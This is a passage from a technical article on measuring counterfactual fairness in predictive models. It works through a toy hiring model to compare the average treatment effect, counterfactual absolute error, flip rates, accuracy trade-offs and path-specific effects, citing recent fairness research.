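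Another approach compares whole distributions of predictions. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) takes the members of one group and measures the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions of their predictions under different values of the attribute. This is the average distance that predictions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the hiring model, it is 0.30 for the score predictor. It is 0 for the shift predictor, which gives half the applicants 0.3 and half 0.7 whichever group they are in. In general, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the predictions with everyone in group 0 and with everyone in group 1 is at least the absolute value of the prediction ATE and at most the mean AE.

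Zuo and colleagues plotted the distributions of predicted grades for factual law students and their counterfactual versions, expecting the two to coincide for a fair predictor. They should, but the distributions can also coincide for an unfair predictor. In the hiring model, each half of the population takes the other half's place after the switch, so pooling both groups gives the same eight scores as before, and the two curves for the score predictor would match exactly. Plotting each group separately avoids this problem.

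### Accuracy and the choice of label

The constant predictor scores the same as the skill predictor on the ATE and the mean AE, but it is no use for choosing whom to hire because it gives every applicant the same number. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fixed output is perfectly counterfactually fair but useless, so they report prediction error alongside their fairness measure.

Fairness can greatly reduce accuracy even when the predictor uses the data. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) compares three predictors on a synthetic dataset using the root mean squared error, which reflects the typical size of a prediction error. An ordinary predictor had an error of 0.006 but a counterfactual unfairness of 0.33. A fair predictor that used only a hidden variable unaffected by the attribute had an error of 0.64. The paper's own method reduced unfairness to 0.0005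 with an error of 0.59. Both measures are needed to see this trade-off, since the paper's method would look like a complete success on unfairness alone and the ordinary predictor would look best on error alone.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the share of positive-negative pairs that the predictor ranks correctly, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1.0, and a predictor that gives everyone the same number scores 0.5. AUC measures only the ranking, so a predictor can have an AUC of 1.0 even if all its probabilities are too low.

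In the hiring model, the AUC depends on whether a positive case means someone the company hired or someone with a fair label of 1.

| Predictor | AUC against the actual outcome | AUC against the fair label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| 2. Skill | 0.875 | 1.0 |
| 3. Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4. Shift | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The company hires on the score, so the score predictor ranks every hired applicant above every rejected one. Without the shift, there are eight combinations of group and skill. Four lead to a job and four do not, which gives sixteen pairs of one hired and one rejected applicant. The skill predictor ranks thirteen pairs correctly, ties on two and ranks one incorrectly. Counting each tie as half gives (13 + 1)/16 = 0.875. In the incorrect pair, the company hired a group 1 applicant with skill 1 and rejected a group 0 applicant with skill 2. The skill predictor ranks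 the more skilled applicant higher, which counts as an error because the company hired the other.

Only the two skill 3 combinations are positive under the fair label, so there are twelve positive-negative pairs. The skill predictor ranks all of them correctly. The score predictor ranks ten correctly and ties on one, for an AUC of 10.5/12 = 0.875. It misranks the pair in which a group 1 applicant with skill 2 scores 4 and a group 0 applicant with skill 3 scores 3.

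The choice of label therefore reverses the order of the two useful predictors without changing any prediction. Readers of a results table need to know which label was used to compute the AUC.

Zhou and colleagues derived the smallest loss of accuracy that perfect counterfactual fairness requires. Their result assumes that the attribute is independent of the noise and that a person's features and attribute together determine the noise. Both hold for skill and score in the hiring model. For mean squared error, the unavoidable increase is

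Var(A) × E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²]

The variance of a fair coin is 0.25. The squared difference is 1 at skills 1 and 2 and 0 at skills 0 and 3, so it averages 0.5, and the increase is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The best unfair predictor predicts every hiring decision exactly. The best fair predictor outputs 0 at skill 0, 1 at skill 3, and 0.5 at skills 1 and 2, where the decision depends on the group.

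This loss of accuracy disappears when predictions are scored against the fair label, because skill alone determines that label. But the fair label is not always the right standard. If the company needed to forecast the outcome correctly, such as whether an employee will stay for a year, the loss would be real even if the attribute had caused part of the difference.

Real records contain no fair labels, so researchers can usually report accuracy only against recorded outcomes. In one experiment on the census income data, Zuo and colleagues reduced the mean AE from 0.229 to 0.016, while accuracy fell from 81.7 to 79.3 percent. Both accuracy figures are measured against the incomes in the census, and nobody knows how the two models would compare against incomes free of the influence of sex.

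### The Pareto front

Because predictors are scored on both unfairness and inaccuracy, there may be no single best one. One predictor dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of predictors that no other predictor dominates. Robertson and colleagues plot it with the absolute prediction ATE on one axis and 1 − AUC on the other, so lower is better on both.

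If we measure unfairness by the mean AE and accuracy by the error against the actual outcome, the score predictor is at (0.30, 0) and the skill predictor is at (0, 0.125). Neither dominates the other, so both are on the front. The constant predictor, at (0, 0.5), is as fair as the skill predictor but less accurate, so it is dominated. The shift predictor, at (0.40, 0.5), is worse than both the score and skill predictors on each measure.

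With the fair label, the score predictor moves to (0.30, 0.125) and the skill predictor to (0, 0). The skill predictor now dominates all the others, so it is the only one on the front.

Averaging two predictors can produce more points on the front. Zhou and colleagues traced a curve by mixing each fair method with an ordinary predictor in varying proportions. An equal mixture of the score and skill predictors, for example, has a mean AE of 0.15 and an AUC of about 0.97 against the actual outcome, which puts it between those two predictors.

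Being on the front means little by itself, because it depends on which predictors are compared and which measures are used. If the researcher had left out the skill predictor, the constant would be on the front, because no other predictor would match its mean AE of 0. If the researcher had also used the ATE instead of the mean AE, the shift predictor would be on the front too, because it would tie with the constant on both measures. A paper that reports how often a method reaches the front should therefore also report the method's competitors and both coordinates.

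### Simulation error

The values so far are exact because the hiring model has few enough combinations to list. Most benchmarks have continuous noise or too many variables for that, so the researcher draws a sample of people.

The average effect within the sample is still exact, because the simulator generates both versions of every person in it. Suppose that 56 of 100 simulated applicants have skill 1 or 2. The sample's base ATE is then exactly 0.56, while the population ATE, which averages over the whole distribution of skill, is still 0.5. The difference of 0.06 comes from random sampling.

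The standard error measures the typical size of such misses. Individual effects on hiring are 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half, so their standard deviation is 0.5. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the base ATE is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. Suppose the researcher instead split the 100 applicants into two groups of 50, set A = 1 for one group and A = 0 for the other, and took the difference between their average outcomes. Outcomes have a variance of 0.1875 under each value of A, so the standard error would be √(0.1875/50 + 0.1875/50), or about 0.087.

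Part of that improvement comes simply from having more data, since 100 pairs contain 200 outcomes. Two separate groups of 100 would also supply 200 outcomes, with a standard error of about 0.061. The remaining difference comes from reusing each person's noise. Buffalo and colleagues give the variance of an ATE estimated from M pairs:

(1/M) × [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)]

The covariance is positive when people who do well under one value of the attribute also tend to do well under the other. In the hiring model it is 0.0625, because the most skilled applicants get the job in either group. The formula gives (0.1875 + 0.1875 − 0.125)/100 = 0.0025, whose square root is 0.05. For separate groups, the covariance is zero, so nothing is subtracted.

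The gain can be much larger than this. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) simulated an economy of 100 households with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 random seeds for each policy. In one version of the experiment, the basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by an estimated 0.039. With pairing, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the runs as independent widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

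Sharma also warns that pairing is less efficient when the two results are negatively correlated. The next table shows this for the shift predictor. Each column uses 200 predictions or outcomes.

| Quantity | True value | Standard error, 100 pairs | Standard error, two separate groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base ATE | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Prediction ATE, score | 0.30 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Prediction ATE, skill | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
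| Prediction ATE, constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction ATE, shift | 0 | 0.040 | 0.028 |

For the skill predictor, pairing removes the simulation error because every individual difference is 0. Separate groups would usually contain slightly different mixes of skill, so a perfectly fair predictor would appear to have a small effect. For the shift predictor, whoever does well in one group does badly in the other, so pairing makes the estimate of the ATE noisier. Pairs are still necessary because the AE and the flip rate require them, but a larger sample reduces the noise. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error for the shift predictor falls to 0.004.

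All these standard errors treat the predictor as fixed. A predictor learned from data would differ slightly if trained on another sample, and adding test applicants doesn't reduce that variation. Researchers estimate it by repeating the whole procedure, including training. Zuo and colleagues, for instance, report means and standard deviations over five runs. When the repetitions use different causal models, a positive prediction ATE on one dataset can cancel a negative one on another, so Robertson and colleagues average the absolute values.

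## What the average treatment effect does not show

Predictor 4 in the hiring model, the shift predictor, has a prediction ATE of 0 even though switching the group reverses the decision for every applicant. The skill predictor also has an ATE of 0, but no applicant gains or loses from the switch. An ATE of 0 means only that gains and losses balance, so it cannot distinguish these two predictors.

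### Fairness on average

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned the average effect into a definition of group fairness. Their population version, "fair on average causal effect" (FACE), requires that

E[Y₁ − Y₀] = 0

over everyone. Their group version, "fair on average causal effect on the treated" (FACT), requires the same for the people who actually have one value of the attribute:

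E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A = a] = 0

They present both as properties of a decision rule, but in their experiments Y is a recorded outcome, such as an income or an arrest, so they estimate effects on outcomes. Replacing Y with Ŷ gives the corresponding tests of a predictor. The shift predictor passes both tests because half of each group applied for each shift.

Nabi and Benkeser (2024) use the same criterion in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*. They derive the most accurate predictor for which a chosen causal effect is zero, and suggest choosing the ATE when any influence of the attribute is unacceptable.

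Khademi and colleagues tested their estimates on 1,000 simulated people with no discrimination built in. Each person has five features drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a higher sum of features makes A = 1 more likely. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features, with weights between 0 and 1, and A has no effect on it. The groups' average outcomes still differ a lot. If all five weights were 0.5, for example, the gap would be about 1.4, more than one standard deviation of the outcome. The estimated ATE was about −1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding error, so it correctly showed no average effect of A where a comparison of group averages would have suggested one.

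The simulation was an easy test because the outcome is an exact linear function of the features, so a regression on those features fits it perfectly and leaves only rounding error. That probably explains why two of the four FACT estimates had p-values below 0.05 despite being smaller than 10⁻¹⁶. Khademi and colleagues sensibly judged the data fair from the size of the estimates. A bigger limitation is that the attribute has no effect on any individual in this simulation, so there are no individual effects to cancel out in the average. An analyst could pass this test with a method that would also call the shift predictor fair.

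On real data, the two criteria sometimes disagreed. For 7,593 police stops in New York in 2014, the odds of arrest for Black-Hispanic men were an estimated 1.31 times those for white men under FACE (p = 0.03), but none of the four FACT estimates was statistically significant. This disagreement could easily be noise, because the FACE estimate was 0.27 on the log-odds scale and the FACT estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.32, with standard errors of 0.16 to 0.19. It is also possible, as Khademi and colleagues suggest, that the criteria differ because they average over different people.

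### From the population to the individual

Plečko and Bareinboim arrange measures like these by how narrowly they select people. Written for predictions, the average effect among people with recorded facts E is

Σᵤ [Ŷ₁(u) − Ŷ₀(u)] × P(u | E)

The bracketed term is one individual's effect, and P(u | E) is how common that kind of individual is among the people selected by E. If E is empty, the formula gives the ATE. If E is "A = 0", it gives the effect for group 0, as in FACT. Adding more facts to E narrows the selection further, until only one kind of individual is left.

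Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if, in every model under consideration, a zero on the first guarantees a zero on the second. Narrower measures are more powerful because a broad average is a weighted sum of narrower ones:

ATE = P(A = 0) × (effect in group 0) + P(A = 1) × (effect in group 1)

If the effect is 0 in both groups, the average treatment effect (ATE) must be 0. But an ATE of 0 does not mean that both group effects are 0, because a positive effect in one group can offset a negative effect in the other. If the effect is 0 only for women, the ATE can still be nonzero because of the attribute's effect for men.

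One example is a startup that hires on gender, age and whether the applicant has a PhD. Being male raises the chance of an offer by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and lowers it by the same amount among older applicants. Half the applicants are young, so the average effect is 0. But women in this model are more likely than men to be young, so being male instead would raise their chance of an offer by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

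| People averaged over | Shift predictor | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Each group separately | 0 in both | 0.036 for women, −0.036 for men |
| Each shift, or each age band | 0.40 for shift 1, −0.40 for shift 0 | 0.20 for younger, −0.20 for older |

Separating the groups reveals the startup's discrimination only because the groups differ in age, and even then it shows less than a fifth of the effect. It does not reveal the shift predictor's effects, because both groups apply for the two shifts equally often. To find those effects in real records, an analyst would have to think of splitting applicants by shift, and the records would have to include each applicant's shift. With a simulator, the analyst can compute every individual effect without searching for the right subgroup.

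### When the ATE equals the demographic parity gap

On many benchmarks, the prediction ATE adds nothing to a plain comparison of group averages. If A is exogenous, then

E[Ŷ | A = 1] = E[Ŷ₁ | A = 1] = E[Ŷ₁]

The first step holds because people who already have A = 1 keep their actual prediction when an intervention sets A to 1. The second holds because the noise terms have the same distribution in both groups, so group 1 is representative of everyone. The same argument gives E[Ŷ | A = 0] = E[Ŷ₀]. Subtracting this from the equation for A = 1 shows that the demographic parity gap equals the prediction ATE.

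A method that only equalises the groups' average predictions will therefore get an ATE of 0 on such a benchmark. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) describes two such methods, both simple. One rescales predictions so that each group has the same mean and standard deviation. The other finds a person's percentile within their own group and assigns the prediction at that percentile of the whole population. Neither needs a causal model. If a results table reports only the ATE, readers cannot tell these methods from one that correctly estimates how the attribute affects each person.

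The ATE and the parity gap differ when the attribute and the prediction share a cause. Suppose that people are equally likely to live in region R = 0 or R = 1, and that they have A = 1 with probability 0.8 if R = 1 and 0.2 if R = 0. A predictor outputs 0.3 + 0.4R. Changing A does not change a person's region, so no prediction changes and the ATE is 0. But 80 percent of people with A = 1 live in region 1, compared with 20 percent of those with A = 0, so the average predictions are 0.62 and 0.38. The resulting parity gap of 0.24 is entirely spurious.

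Suppose someone closes the gap by subtracting 0.24 from every prediction in group 1. Both groups then average 0.38, but the ATE is −0.24 because people from the same region get different predictions depending on their group. The adjusted predictor does better than the original on the parity gap but worse on the ATE. A benchmark needs at least one confounded case like this for its ATE results to distinguish causal methods from methods that equalise averages.

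Some people would object to the first predictor too, since lenders have used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Counterfactual fairness permits it because region is a cause of A in this model, not a consequence. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, confirms in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the definition allows predictors to use causes of the protected attribute. He notes that anyone who finds this unacceptable can add those causes to the list of protected attributes. The ATE of 0 is correct for A, but it does not show whether using region is fair.

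### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter claim more broadly that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent. If so, a simulator's counterfactuals would add little to a comparison of the groups' predictions, even one that covers whole distributions and not just averages.

They first argue that a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy parity because it relies on latent variables, which are independent of the attribute, so its predictions have the same distribution in every group. The conclusion follows if the latent variables are independent of the attribute, and they support this premise by noting that nothing causes the protected attribute in any of the causal models they know of. In the region example, something does cause the attribute, and the predictor is counterfactually fair without satisfying parity.

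Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the two criteria are equivalent if and only if no unblocked path in the causal graph connects the attribute to the part of the features that it does not affect. The arrow from region to A is such a path. Their theorem also assumes that no effects exactly cancel each other, which excludes the shift predictor.

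Training a predictor to have an ATE of 0 can produce exact cancellation, because one way to reach 0 is for some people's losses to offset other people's gains. In a model with randomly chosen weights, exact cancellation would be a coincidence.

The argument in the other direction is weaker. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity, rename its output a latent variable, and define a new predictor that returns this variable. Since latent variables do not respond to the attribute, the new predictor counts as counterfactually fair. For the shift predictor, this would mean treating the output of 0.3 or 0.7 as a fixed trait of the applicant, but in the hiring model the output changes from one value to the other when the group changes.

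Silva calls this mistake reification, or treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter state that their result concerns an analyst who has only a predictor and may build any causal model around it. But a benchmark's designer has already fixed the causal model, so Silva's objection is decisive there.

Silva also gives a counterexample in which A is exogenous. In its simplest form, each person has two potential scores, X₀ and X₁, one for each group. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The predictor outputs whichever score the person actually has. Both groups have the same distribution of predictions, so the parity gap and the ATE are 0 whatever the value of ρ. The mean AE is 2√((1 − ρ)/π), which gives very different results:

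| Correlation ρ | Parity gap | Prediction ATE | Mean AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.13 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |

We observe only one score per person, so no data can determine ρ, not even data from an experiment that assigned A at random. An equation such as X = A + noise fixes ρ by assumption, because each person has a single noise term that serves for both groups. Silva points out that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness in such a model, but only because of that assumption. The hiring model's score equation has this form, and shifting each group's scores to the same average also recovers differences in skill exactly. A benchmark made up entirely of additive equations will therefore make methods that only equalise groups look better than they are.

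The dispute also depends on which version of counterfactual fairness is meant. In one of Rosenblatt and Witter's examples, a predictor forecasts success for people who are charming and short or uncharming and tall. Charm is assigned at random with equal odds, and nobody observes it. Every forecast flips when height changes, yet they count the predictor as counterfactually fair because each person is equally likely to succeed at either height. The forecasts flip in the same pattern as the shift predictor's. But because nobody observes charm, this predictor does satisfy the probability version of the definition, while failing the unit-level version.

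Silva concedes that predictions can match in distribution and still differ for every individual, but considers such cases useless in practice. For example, a predictor might use one random number for people in group 0 and an unrelated one for people in group 1. Few people would build such a predictor on purpose, but a simulator saves all the noise, so checking for this problem takes almost no extra work.

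### Effects that cancel across datasets

Averaging ATEs over datasets can hide effects in the same way. For example, ATEs of +0.1 and −0.1 average to 0, while their absolute values average 0.1.

The sign of the effect is often meaningless. When a random generator labels the groups arbitrarily, +0.1 and −0.1 describe the same degree of unfairness with the labels swapped. A signed average is also worth reporting if the labels have meaning, since it shows whether a method tends to favour one group.

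Even an average of absolute values needs a measure of spread, because an average of 0.1 over ten datasets could mean 0.1 on each, or 0 on nine and 1.0 on the tenth. Absolute values also make random error look like unfairness. If a perfectly fair predictor's estimated ATE had a standard error of 0.024, as the skill predictor's did with two separate groups of 100 applicants, the absolute estimates would average about 0.02, and adding datasets would not reduce that average. Pairing avoids this problem for the skill predictor.

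Taking the absolute value of each dataset's average treatment effect does not stop positive and negative effects on different people in that dataset from cancelling out. The shift predictor would still score 0 on every dataset.

### The case for the ATE

The main argument for the ATE is that analysts can estimate it from real records under weaker assumptions than individual effects require. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that an analyst can estimate the average by comparing similar people who have different values of the attribute. Each kind of person must occur in both groups, and the records must include the common causes of the attribute and the outcome. The analyst does not need to know how one person's two outcomes are related, which is the unobservable ρ in Silva's example.

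An average such as the ATE is the right measure of whether a hiring system gives one group more offers overall because of group membership, and the shift predictor does not. But that use doesn't justify reporting only the ATE on a synthetic benchmark, where individual effects are also available.

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, found a way to learn something about individuals from averages alone. Let p₀ be the share of people the predictor would accept if everyone were in group 0, and p₁ the share if everyone were in group 1. If a person's two decisions were statistically independent, they would differ for a share of people equal to

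I = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

Chikahara and colleagues prove that the true share is at most 2I, regardless of how the two decisions are related. They apply this bound to effects along causal paths that an analyst has judged unfair. If all paths count as unfair, the share equals the flip rate.

The proof starts with the people who would gain by moving to group 1. They are accepted in group 1 and rejected in group 0, so their share cannot exceed p₁ or 1 − p₀. Similarly, the share who would lose cannot exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁. If p₀ + p₁ is at most 1, the smaller limits are p₁ and p₀, so the flip rate is at most s = p₀ + p₁. In this case, 2I − s = s(1 − s) + (p₀ − p₁)², which is never negative, so the flip rate is also at most 2I. Swapping acceptance and rejection proves the same bound when p₀ + p₁ is greater than 1. The flip rate also has a lower limit, |p₁ − p₀|, which is the absolute ATE of the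 decisions.

For the hiring model, with a cut-off of 0.5, the limits are as follows.

| Predictor | p₀ | p₁ | Lower limit | True flip rate | Upper limit, 2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2. Skill | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3. Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The upper limit does better than the ATE on the shift predictor because it shows that every decision could change, and all of them do. But for the skill predictor, it allows for up to 75 percent of decisions changing when none do. For the score predictor, it exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative.

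A low upper limit guarantees that few people are affected, but few useful predictors have one. When p₀ and p₁ both equal p, the limit is 4p(1 − p), which falls below 0.05 only if the predictor accepts fewer than about 1.3 percent of people or more than about 98.7 percent. A training method that pushes the limit towards zero therefore favours predictors that give almost everyone the same decision. Chikahara and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too strict, and test how much it reduces accuracy.

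Their simulation concerns hiring for a physically demanding job. They counted gender's direct influence and its influence through the number of children as unfair, but allowed its influence through physical strength. They trained on 5,000 simulated applicants, tested on 1,000, and repeated this ten times. An earlier method that constrains only the mean unfair effect brought that mean close to zero, but the share of individuals affected and the variation in effects between people with different features both stayed well above zero. This shows that unfair effects can cancel out in the mean through ordinary training, without anyone designing a predictor to make them cancel.

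Penalising the upper limit brought all these measures close to zero but reduced accuracy. With logistic regression, accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared with 83.4 percent for the method that constrains the mean and 76.1 percent for dropping every feature on an unfair path. In a separate run with a neural network, unfair effects remained for about 5.0 percent of individuals. When Chikahara and colleagues penalised the true share, which the simulator supplies, this fell to 2.6 percent, but results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

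They also tested a method that aims for individual fairness by assuming additive noise. It failed on the main simulation, where the noise in the number of children is multiplied by the applicant's qualifications, but succeeded on new data with additive noise, where it matched their own method's accuracy of 72.5 percent.

For the census income data, only the mean effect and the upper limit could be reported, because the other measures require the true causal model. Logistic regression was 75.2 percent accurate with the fairness penalty and 79.7 percent accurate without a fairness constraint. About three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting an income of $50,000 or less for everyone would have been roughly as accurate as the penalized model.

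## What the counterfactual error does not show

The counterfactual absolute error (AE) counts each person's change in either direction, so it includes gains and losses that cancel out in the ATE. It is also exact in a simulator that stores everyone's noise terms. However, it does not show whether anyone's decision changes or whether the attribute's influence is unfair, and the same predictors can rank differently depending on how the AE is summarized.

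### Mean, median and maximum

Suppose one predictor changes everyone's output by 0.10 when the attribute is switched, while another changes the output by 0.60 for 20 of every 100 people and leaves the other 80 unaffected.

| Predictor | Mean AE | Median AE | Maximum AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Concentrated | 0.12 | 0 | 0.60 |

The concentrated predictor looks fairer by the median but less fair by the mean and the maximum. If it affected 10 people instead of 20, its mean would fall to 0.06. It would then look fairer by both the median and the mean, and less fair only by the maximum.

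Robertson and colleagues compare methods by the median and the maximum. The median can miss any harm that affects fewer than half of people. The maximum depends on the sample size. If one person in 1,000 has an AE of 0.60 and everyone else has 0, a sample of 100 has about a 90 percent chance of including no affected person, while a sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. Researchers should therefore report, for each group, the mean, a high percentile such as the 99th, and the share of people whose AE exceeds a stated threshold. If they also report the maximum, they should give the sample size.

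Even the mean has more than one version. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, use a measure they call counterfactual causal influence. They draw two values of the attribute independently from the population and average the absolute difference between the resulting predictions. Sometimes the two values are the same, which adds nothing to the average. If a share p of the population is in group 1 and A is exogenous, the result is

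2p(1 − p) × mean AE

For the score predictor, this is 0.15 when the groups are equal in size and 0.054 when group 1 makes up a tenth of the population, even though the predictor treats each applicant the same way in both cases. Both measures are 0 for the same predictors, so the choice between them matters only for comparing degrees of unfairness.

### Small changes that reverse decisions

An applicant whose two predictions are 0.51 and 0.49 has an AE of only 0.02, but a company with a cut-off of 0.5 would accept one version and reject the other. An applicant with predictions of 0.90 and 0.60 has an AE of 0.30, but the company would accept both versions.

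The mean AE is the flip rate averaged over all possible cut-offs. A decision flips when the cut-off falls between a person's two predictions, so if someone picked the cut-off at random between 0 and 1, the chance of a flip would equal that person's AE. For the score predictor, the flip rate is 25 percent at a cut-off of 0.2, 50 percent at 0.5 and 0 at 0.9, and it averages 30 percent over the whole range. A company that uses one cut-off, however, needs the flip rate at that cut-off, and at nearby values if it might change the cut-off.

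Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give an extreme example. A company has hired 49 percent of women and 51 percent of men, and its records contain no other information about applicants, so the best prediction is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company rejects all the women and accepts all the men, and a gap of 2 percentage points becomes a gap of 100. They call this bias amplification. The opposite, bias amelioration, happens when a large gap in predictions leads to a smaller gap in decisions.

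To separate the two sources of the gap, they define the margin complement as the decision minus the prediction, with acceptance counted as 1. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for men and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for women. The difference, 0.98, is the part of the gap that the cut-off creates, and the remaining 0.02 was already in the predictions. In the Broward County reoffending data, they found that the cut-off contributed to the racial gap along the direct, indirect and spurious paths.

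If the company has only ten jobs, whether it accepts one applicant also depends on its predictions for all the others. Silva points out that counterfactual fairness was designed for predictions about separate individuals, not for decisions that link them. Anyone who measures flips in this setting has to state whether only one applicant switches groups or all of them switch at once.

### Effects that offset each other within one person

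Although the AE cannot cancel across people, the attribute can affect one person in two ways that cancel. Consider a predictor for the hiring model that outputs

0.5 + 0.2A − 0.1X

The direct effect is the change in the output when A changes and the score stays at its group 0 value, X₀. The indirect effect is the further change when the score moves to its group 1 value, X₁:

Direct effect = Ŷ(1, X₀) − Ŷ(0, X₀)

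Indirect effect = Ŷ(1, X₁) − Ŷ(1, X₀)

For a group 0 applicant with skill 1, the output starts at 0.4. Changing only A raises it to 0.6. Letting the score rise from 1 to 3 then brings the output back to 0.4. For every applicant, the direct effect is +0.2 and the indirect effect is −0.2, so the ATE and the AE are both 0.

The skill predictor, 0.1 + 0.15(X − 2A), works in the same way as adding 0.2 for membership of group 1, although the latter looks like favouritism. The skill predictor subtracts the two unearned points, which gives it a direct effect of −0.30 that cancels its indirect effect of +0.30. An analyst cannot tell from the AE alone whether a predictor makes a deliberate correction or has two biases that happen to balance.

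The balance also depends on the test. If the company switched to one that gave nobody extra points but kept the same formulas, the AE would rise from 0 to 0.20 for the first predictor and to 0.30 for the skill predictor.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) found evidence of offsetting effects in AI résumé screeners. They built 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, and had four language models and four vision-language models score them from 0 to 100. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, the direct and indirect effects were both statistically significant and had opposite signs, while the total effect was indistinguishable from zero. These are average effects, so individual AEs in those six cases could still be large.

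An effect is direct only relative to the variables the analyst has listed. Yu and colleagues found significant direct effects in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not explicitly show the protected attribute. A screener can respond only to what is in the résumé, so unless these effects came from estimation error, they must have passed through something in it that the analysis of qualifications, names and addresses did not fully capture.

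### When an effect may be legitimate

Path-specific fairness prohibits only effects along paths judged unfair. Nabi and Benkeser define such an effect as the difference between the outcome when the attribute is set to 1 along the unfair paths and 0 along the others, and the outcome when it is set to 0 everywhere. They average this difference over the population, but a simulator can also compute its absolute value for each person, which gives a path-specific AE.

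If the company considers the test score a legitimate basis for hiring, only the direct path from A to the prediction is unfair.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | AE | AE along the direct path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score: 0.1 + 0.15X | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Skill: 0.1 + 0.15(X − 2A) | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 + 0.2A − 0.1X | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the view of which path is acceptable changes, the score predictor goes from least fair to fairest, and the skill predictor goes from perfectly fair to least fair. The predictors and the data stay the same.

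*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) applies the path-specific definition of fairness from the appendix of *Counterfactual Fairness* to university admissions. The definition keeps each applicant's choice of department and changes only their sex. If there are no hidden common causes, a model satisfies the definition exactly when admission is independent of sex within each department. Two models could explain the 14-point gap at Berkeley. The model in which departments have different admission rates satisfies the definition, but the one in which the university penalises women directly does not.

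Discrimination law draws a similar distinction. Yu and colleagues describe how a disparate impact case proceeds under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The plaintiff must first show a disparity, often with the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The company in the hiring model hires 25 percent of group 0 and 75 percent of group 1, so the rule would flag group 0. The employer can then argue that the disparity comes from job-related criteria and is consistent with business necessity.

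Dutta and colleagues give the example of a weightlifting test for firefighters, who may have to carry people out of burning buildings. But the defence does not cover every test. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose aptitude tests were not related to the job. EU law has a similar idea called objective justification. According to Robertson and colleagues, it includes a proportionality test, which allows a justified indirect effect to persist only as far as necessary.

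A separate question is how large a permitted effect may be. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two forms of business necessity. Under the weak form, a predictor may reproduce the effect found in actual outcomes, but the cut-off may not change its size. Under the strong form, the cut-off may change it by any amount. If a court permitted the path in their hiring example, the weak form would allow the original gap of 2 percentage points, and the strong form would allow all 100.

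### Removing every effect or only some

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, argue that removing every indirect effect can be too restrictive. In their example, an analyst asks a language model for fictional applicant profiles to test an employment service. The analyst removes the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keeps the effects that run through education. One reason to allow this is that a better-educated applicant may be better at the job, whatever caused the difference in education. A predictor with an AE of 0 could not use the part of an applicant's education that depends on sex.

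A job-related variable can reflect earlier discrimination. Kusner and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose risk of default depends on having a job, which in turn depends partly on whether employers are prejudiced. A lender who treats employment as a legitimate factor penalises the applicant for that prejudice a second time. Removing the total effect of the protected attribute prevents this without requiring the lender to decide which steps in the applicant's history were fair.

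Whether a path deserves an exemption seems to depend on what the attribute changes along it. In the hiring model, the path through the score adds only the two unearned points, which the company can subtract without losing information about skill. Suppose instead that group 1 had received training that made its members two points better at the job. The score equation would still be X = U + 2A, and every AE in the table would be the same, but subtracting the two points would now discard a real difference in ability. The case for an exemption would be much stronger, though people may still object that only one group received the training.

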